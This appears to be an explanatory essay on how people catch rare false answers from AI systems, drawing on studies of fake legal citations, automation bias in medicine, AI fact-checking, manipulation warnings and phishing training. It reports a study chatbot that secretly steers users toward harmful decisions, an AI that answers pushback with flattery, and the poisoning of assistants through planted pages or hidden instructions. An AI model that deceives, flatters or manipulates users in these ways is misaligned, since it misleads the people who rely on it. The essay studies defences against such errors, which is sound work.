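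Opposing lawyers should be the readers most likely to catch invented citations, because they know the subject, know what the other side wants, and gain from exposing a mistake.

Yet opposing lawyers often miss these errors. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog, in which one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer replied without questioning them, then drafted a court order that cited them as real, which the trial judge adopted. In another California case, the opposing lawyers seem to have learned of the invented citations only when the appeals court raised the issue.

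UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports a similar failure. Appeal judges preparing for a hearing found at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief and ten that misrepresented the law. They asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had told them about the errors.

One reason is the cost of checking. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that clients have to pay for the time it takes, and that many citations support uncontroversial points, so an opponent has little reason to look them up. Thomas Wilkinson, a lawyer quoted by ABA Journal, says that lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citation only if it seemed odd or supported more than a routine point. Saving effort in this way is sensible, and it also leads people to stop checking reliable machines. But it means that an invented case is least likely to be caught when it supports an unimportant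 point. A planted falsehood would presumably concern something important, so an opponent would be more likely to look it up.

These cases don't show what share of invented citations anyone catches. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers only cases that a court has addressed, not the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. The 2,334 known cases might be most of the total or a small part of it. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) suggests that a judge could one day base a ruling on a decision that never existed. In the dog dispute, a trial judge had already adopted an order that cited two fictitious decisions.

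### Errors that look like good work

An invented case is unusually easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. Other legal errors can't be caught this way. Hicks lists real cases that don't support the point at issue, real cases that a higher court has overturned, and arguments that subtly hurt the client. Catching the first requires reading the case carefully, and catching the last requires a lawyer who knows the client. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that a reviewer who only confirms that a case exists may miss these subtler errors.

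Even specialist legal research tools that search real documents before answering gave false information 17% to 33% of the time in tests by Varun Magesh and colleagues, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

A false answer about a drug interaction is more like a misstated court case than an invented one, because both drugs exist and the answer may even cite a real leaflet. Unlike a litigant, the patient also has no opponent who would benefit from finding the mistake.

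### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Unlike court records, an experiment can show how many errors go unnoticed, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. The best examples come from medicine.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 had completed a 20-hour AI course and that about 70% used the chatbot. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases.

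Doctors in the trial scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy when some of the chatbot's suggestions were wrong, compared with 84.9% when all were right. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The errors lowered scores considerably even though the doctors had 20 hours of training and were free to ignore the chatbot.

However, both groups had access to the chatbot, so the comparison combines two effects. Some doctors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis, which is a failure to resist a falsehood, while others may have been wrong all along and only missed out on good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

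Experience helps professionals catch an AI's errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

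| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of those mammograms. We can't tell how much the ten good suggestions contributed, because every reader saw them.

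Experts may also have less to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found gains at every level of experience among 46 doctors.

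### When the errors are genuinely rare

Error rates of 30% or 50% are far higher than 1 in 500. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with a much closer rate. The AI was an image model, not a chatbot, and its errors were its own mistakes rather than planted ones. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, read cases with and without its help. The prediction they saw was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%.

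In 93 of those 120 readings, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong when working alone, so in only 12 did the pathologist give up a correct diagnosis. Overall, the model corrected more mistakes than it caused.

Only these 12 diagnoses and the 27 that didn't match the model's error can have been right without help, which makes at most 39 of the 120. So when pathologists had been right alone, they ended up with the model's wrong answer at least 31% of the time (12 of 39).

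In this trial, the model mostly failed on cases that pathologists also found hard, so its mistakes did little extra damage. Someone planting a falsehood could instead choose a case that doctors normally get right. Each error would then do much more harm, and the relevant figure would be the 31% or more who gave way.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a lower figure. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, and they dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so experts must have switched in a higher share of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Time pressure didn't make experts switch more often, but it did seem to make their estimates worse when they switched.

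### Fact checks that are sometimes wrong

Members of the public have less expertise. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw ChatGPT 3.5's verdict on each headline, though that model is now very old.

The model labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. Of the 20 true headlines, it labelled three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure. Its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When it labelled a true headline as false, the share of people who believed that headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. Belief in the two false headlines it labelled as unsure rose by about nine points.

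A model can therefore be very good at spotting falsehoods and still mislead people about the truths it mislabels. But the effect was fairly small. Most people who would have believed a mislabelled headline still did, perhaps because they had read the story elsewhere or had noticed that the model was often unsure. Fact checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, so readers could use good information when they had it.

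Later systems are far better fact-checkers. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o with web search correctly classified 49 of 55 news items. Participants who had misjudged an item changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and those who had judged correctly almost always kept their view.

But the researchers removed the six items that the system got wrong before the experiment began. Participants therefore saw only correct advice, so the study can't show whether they would have resisted a mistake. An assistant that changes the minds of four in five people who are wrong might also mislead many people who are right when it errs. Experiments with deliberately misleading chatbots give some reason to expect this.

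### How often people check

There is little good data on how often users open an assistant's sources. The closest figure comes from the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which another group could click a button to see ChatGPT's verdict on a headline. Those judging whether headlines were true did so for an average of 21.6 of the 40 headlines.

This average combines two groups. About half of the participants with the button looked at nearly every verdict, with a mean of 36.7, and the rest looked at a mean of 7.5. Participants clicked about as often for true headlines as for false ones, so suspicion doesn't seem to have guided them to the false ones. They were using an AI to check the news rather than checking the AI itself, and each check took one click. Users of an assistant would presumably check less often when they have to find and read a separate source.

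A March 2026 paper found that service workers failed to verify AI-generated content mainly because nobody else seemed to care about errors, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. Liu and colleagues report that lawyers who filed invented citations have often told judges that they lacked the time to check.

Users can treat a citation as a substitute for checking the answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve.

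Some users check an answer by challenging the assistant, but this is unreliable. In a Harvard study reported by Axios, consultants tried to expose errors in an AI's output. The more they pushed back, the more the AI tried to persuade them, for example with flattery. A user who asks the assistant whether it is sure about the painkiller may just get a more persuasive argument for the same false answer.

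### Judging without the assistant

A person has to rely on their own judgement to catch an error that no second source exposes. The experiment by Rani and colleagues suggests that regular help from an AI could weaken that judgement.

Sixty-seven people took part in a four-week study. In each of three sessions, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot, judged them again, and judged four new items alone. The chatbot's help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But by week four, accuracy on the new items had fallen 15.3 points from the first session.

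The decline in accuracy came almost entirely from fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. If people had only become more trusting, they should also have accepted more of the real items, so the result looks more like a loss of skill than an increase in trust. About a quarter of participants thought they were getting better, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*.

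The evidence for a lasting loss is weak, however. Accuracy at the start of each session, before participants had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence may explain part of the larger drop. The study also had no comparison group that judged news for a month without the chatbot. It shows more convincingly that a month of correct, well-explained answers did not make people better at judging news on their own.

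Even a short-term drop matters, because these participants did worst just after the assistant had been helpful, and that is when users have to catch a false answer in ordinary use.

Mitchell and colleagues revive a concern about professionals that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. As a system does more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when it fails. The patient with the heart condition has little pharmacological skill to lose, and a pharmacist is the patient's best check against the error. If the pharmacist has come to rely on the same assistant, they may be less able to catch it.

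## What helps people catch a rare false answer?

A pharmacist can catch the false answer about the painkiller only if something prompts them to question it. A general warning that the assistant lies would do this, but it might also make them distrust the other 499 answers, which are sound. A good safeguard therefore has to work when nearly every answer is true and leave people willing to use the true ones. Most experiments test only whether people resist the false ones.

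### Warnings during a conversation

In October 2026, Smith and colleagues reported testing DISARM, their warning interface, with 488 people. Each person chose a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money, and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot. The chatbot secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. Of the 488 people, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used one with DISARM added.

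After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displays a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply: emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appears under each manipulative reply. A user who clicks on the reply sees the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it may be influencing them and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counts the tactics used so far.

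On a scale from 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They also rated the chatbot's intentions lower (3.5 against 5.0 out of 7) and its advice as more biased. DISARM had a much larger effect than the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop, perhaps because it connects each warning to a particular phrase and explains what the phrase is for.

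But both groups used the same manipulative chatbot, so everyone who became suspicious was right to. The study therefore can't show whether people would keep trusting an honest chatbot that occasionally displayed a mistaken tag. One result weakly suggests that they might not. After the researchers had revealed the deception to everyone, belief that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart had fallen further among people who had used DISARM than in the other group.

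DISARM also used information that no real warning system would have. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, and the interface displayed that plan. When Smith and colleagues asked another AI to identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with two human readers was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The two readers agreed only moderately with each other.

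The evidence on email warnings has the same gap. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent them simulated phishing emails. Employees who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. Those who saw a short warning above the email clicked 1,427 times, and those who saw a detailed one clicked 1,289 times, which was not significantly better. The company put these warnings only on the simulated phishing emails, so every warning was correct, and some employees may have learned that a warning meant a drill.

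A real warning system would sometimes flag true answers. If 1 answer in 500 is false, a system that flags 80% of false answers and 1% of true ones would be right in only about 14% of its warnings. For half its warnings to be right, it could flag at most about 1 in 600 true answers.

Automated detectors that read a model's internal activity are still far from reliably catching rare false answers. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that detectors matched to a particular kind of deception did better than a single general one, and that existing detectors can flag honest answers as deceptive.

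### Verdicts from a second AI

Even an accurate warning doesn't help if people reject it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge ten written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Half the accounts were largely true stories with lies embedded in them. Beside each account, participants saw a verdict and a confidence level that they thought came from a lie-detection tool. The tool was fictitious, and the researchers made its verdicts right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other.

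People with the accurate tool did worse than the tool alone. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76 and the tool scored 0.90. People with the poor tool scored 0.57, not significantly better than the tool's 0.54.

People resisted the tool most when it called an account deceptive. The more confident that verdict was, the further their ratings moved from it. Part of this effect comes from how it was measured, because a confident verdict sits at the end of the scale and leaves more room to disagree. But the same is true of confident verdicts of truthfulness, and people's distance from those didn't grow significantly with confidence.

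People who thought they were better than the tool at spotting lies followed its judgments less. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people tend to believe others by default and are wary of falsely accusing someone. The second reason may matter less for an assistant's user, who can doubt an answer without insulting anyone.

Rejecting the tool was a mistake in this experiment because half the accounts were deceptive. If only 1 in 500 were deceptive, nearly all accusations would be wrong, even from the accurate tool, and people would do better to treat each one as a reason to look something up.

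### When does a second assistant add evidence?

A user can ask a second assistant the same question and compare the answers, rather than asking it for a verdict on the first answer. This helps less if the second assistant is likely to repeat the first one's falsehood.

Suppose the first assistant gives 1 false answer in 500 yes-or-no questions, and the second makes unrelated mistakes on 2% of them. Over 500 questions, they will disagree about 11 times, and one of those disagreements will usually involve the first assistant's false answer. A user who checks every disagreement makes about 11 checks for each falsehood found and misses 2% of the falsehoods. The fairly perceptive user in the first section makes about 43 checks for each falsehood found and misses 40%.

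Agreement is informative too. If r is the chance that the second assistant repeats a falsehood from the first, agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is false by r/0.98. If their mistakes are unrelated, r is 0.02 and the odds fall to about a fiftieth. If both assistants rely on the same source half the time, r is about 0.5 and the odds only halve. If they always share the source of the falsehood, agreement is no evidence that the answer is true.

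A second assistant from another developer should help most against hidden instructions or altered weights, because these affect only the first assistant. It helps less when both were trained on the same poisoned text or found the same planted web page. If both cite the same page, the user still has only one source for the claim. Two products with different names may also run on the same model.

A second person may not help either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes conflicting results on whether having two people search for a rare target reduces the share they miss.

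### Checking the answers that matter most

Users can decide which answers to verify by asking how much harm a false one would do. This doesn't require them to suspect that any answer is false.

Suppose someone receives 500 answers, each with a 1 in 500 chance of being false. A mistake would cost $20 on 490 of them and $20,000 on the other ten. A check takes $2 worth of the user's time and always exposes a falsehood.

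| Answers checked | Cost of checking | Average loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chosen at random | $20 | about $8 |
| The ten serious ones | $20 | $400 |
| All 500 | $1,000 | about $420 |

Ten well-chosen checks avoid 95% of the loss that 500 checks would. Ten random checks cost more than they save. The advantage of choosing well is greater if somebody has planted the falsehood among the serious questions, because ten checks on those questions would certainly find it, while ten random checks would find it 2% of the time.

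More generally, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is false, d is the chance that the check would expose it, L is the loss if it went undetected, and c is the cost of checking. In this example, the user should check any answer where a mistake would cost more than $1,000. If checks exposed only half the falsehoods, the figure would be $2,000.

This method works as long as false answers are common enough to make serious answers worth checking. It doesn't require users to distrust true answers, because an answer that passes a check becomes more credible. Users still have to recognise which answers are serious, however. Since nearly every check finds nothing wrong, a fixed habit, such as always calling a pharmacist before taking a new drug, would probably last longer than deciding each time whether to check.

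### Links to sources

A link to a source makes checking cheaper. If it cut the cost from $2 to 50 cents, the user in the example should check any answer where a mistake would cost more than $250.

This helps only if the user opens the link, and people rarely ask for sources even when they have a reason to. In the DISARM experiment, only 1.1% of the messages from people who received warnings asked for evidence or tried to verify a claim, while 40.5% offered no resistance.

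The source also has to be independent of the falsehood. If an assistant took its claim from a planted web page, that page will appear to confirm it. For the painkiller question, the official leaflet or a pharmacist's own reference would be a better check than the page the assistant found.

### Answering before seeing the AI's view

Someone who writes down their own answer first can at least notice when the assistant disagrees, and an answer that matches their own raises no needless suspicion. But this depends on the user knowing something about the subject. A pharmacist who believes that two drugs interact has a reason to look again when the assistant says they are safe together, while a patient with no view has nothing to compare the assistant's answer with.

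Recording an answer first also gives people little protection against an argument. All of Jones and colleagues' participants answered first, and many still gave up a confident, correct answer. People in the DISARM study also rated their beliefs in advance, and the ratings of those who got no warning still moved 15 points. Because everyone took this step, these experiments can't show how much worse people would have done without it.

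A disagreement is most useful when it prompts the user to check the answer outside the conversation. If the user tries to settle it by talking to the assistant, they give the assistant another chance to persuade them.

### Comparing answers across users

One person may have little chance of noticing a falsehood, but when many people receive the same one, a report from anyone who notices it can protect the rest. Lain and colleagues tested this with email by giving about 21,000 employees a button to report suspicious messages.

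About 10% of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, very probably at least one within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports uncovered 252 real large-scale phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

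Many reports were false alarms. Of the 7,191 reported emails that weren't part of the drills, about half were harmless, a third were spam or newsletters, and about 18% were neither. But an automatic filter handled most reports, and staff examined only about 1.5 a day. Employees could report an email without deciding whether it was malicious, so being cautious took little effort. Employees who received confirmation that they had reported a malicious email went on to report more.

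An assistant could have a similar button that sends an answer to a specialist. It would help least against a falsehood aimed at one person, since nobody else would see the answer and be able to report it.

Answers from an assistant are harder to compare than emails. A phishing campaign usually sends many people nearly the same message, but an assistant writes each answer anew, so two accurate answers may differ in wording and detail. Someone would have to compare the claims rather than the wording, and the conversations are often private.

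### Planted test items

Airports show screeners fake threats because real ones are rare. Their X-ray systems add images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, which is called threat image projection. When a screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

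In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system aimed to add a threat image to 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. This is good evidence that planted threats measure a real skill, even though screeners in an earlier study at an international airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic.

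The analysis of screeners had no comparison group without planted items, so it doesn't show that planting them improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the planted-item system compared with airports that didn't. The paper also provides more controlled evidence from its own experiments, in which people searched for rare letters among similar shapes.

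In one of these experiments, people found 68.7% of the rare letters without planted items and 74.4% when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a target into 150 ordinary ones. False alarms stayed below 2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an older method that used bursts of frequent targets with feedback. That method increased false alarms, so planted items may sometimes do so too.

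The benefit was also narrow. When people searched for both T and O but only one of them was ever planted, they got no better at finding the other. Practice on invented court cases might therefore do little to help a lawyer catch a real case that an assistant has misdescribed. A developer can't imitate a planted falsehood closely without knowing its subject.

Test items would cause other problems in an assistant. At the airport's rate, a user would see 14 or 15 deliberately false answers in every 500, compared with one real falsehood. The assistant would have to reveal each one before the user acted on it, and some users might reasonably stop trusting an assistant that lied to test them. Measuring a person's skill would also take a long time. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted items per screener gave a minimally reliable score, and someone who asked 20 questions a day would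 need nearly six months to see that many. The method seems better suited to professionals who review an assistant's answers, because their employer can plant errors and remove them before anyone else sees them.

In another remedy, researchers eliminated the prevalence effect in the laboratory by asking people to choose the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People therefore had to choose an item even when there was no target. When researchers in a later experiment also asked them to decide whether the chosen item was really a target, the effect returned. An AI user could choose the most doubtful of ten answers and look it up, relying on outside evidence instead of making that second judgement themselves. The experiments did not test this version.

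### Training people to notice

Companies have spent years training employees to recognise phishing emails, but large trials have found little benefit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed an eight-month randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who clicked a link in a simulated phishing email saw one of four kinds of training page, or an ordinary error page if they were in the control group.

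Across ten emails, trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. In the control group, 1.6% of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. Similarly, the effect of choosing a falsehood to suit its recipient could easily outweigh a modest gain from a course on AI errors.

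The benefit was small partly because people barely looked at the training. They ended more than half the sessions within ten seconds and completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Training can also backfire. In the study by Lain and colleagues, employees whom the company sent to a voluntary training page took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, while those it didn't send there took 2,155. Of the surveyed employees who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) also found training ineffective among 12,511 people at an American financial technology company.

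Many companies can't tell from their own records whether phishing training works. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) points out that whether employees receive training depends on how they behaved in earlier drills, so the records can't separate any effect of the training from lasting differences between people. Click rates also don't measure whether employees respond to legitimate emails, so an employee who ignored every email would have a perfect score.

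These trials gave drills to both the trained and untrained groups, so they measure the effect of the lessons, not the drills. In a later study by Lain and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues describe, employees who received training did no better than those who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed future drills. This suggests that reminders may account for much of the benefit. A reminder can make someone look again at a suspicious sender's address, but a patient who rereads a well-written false answer will still need to check it against the leaflet or with the pharmacist.
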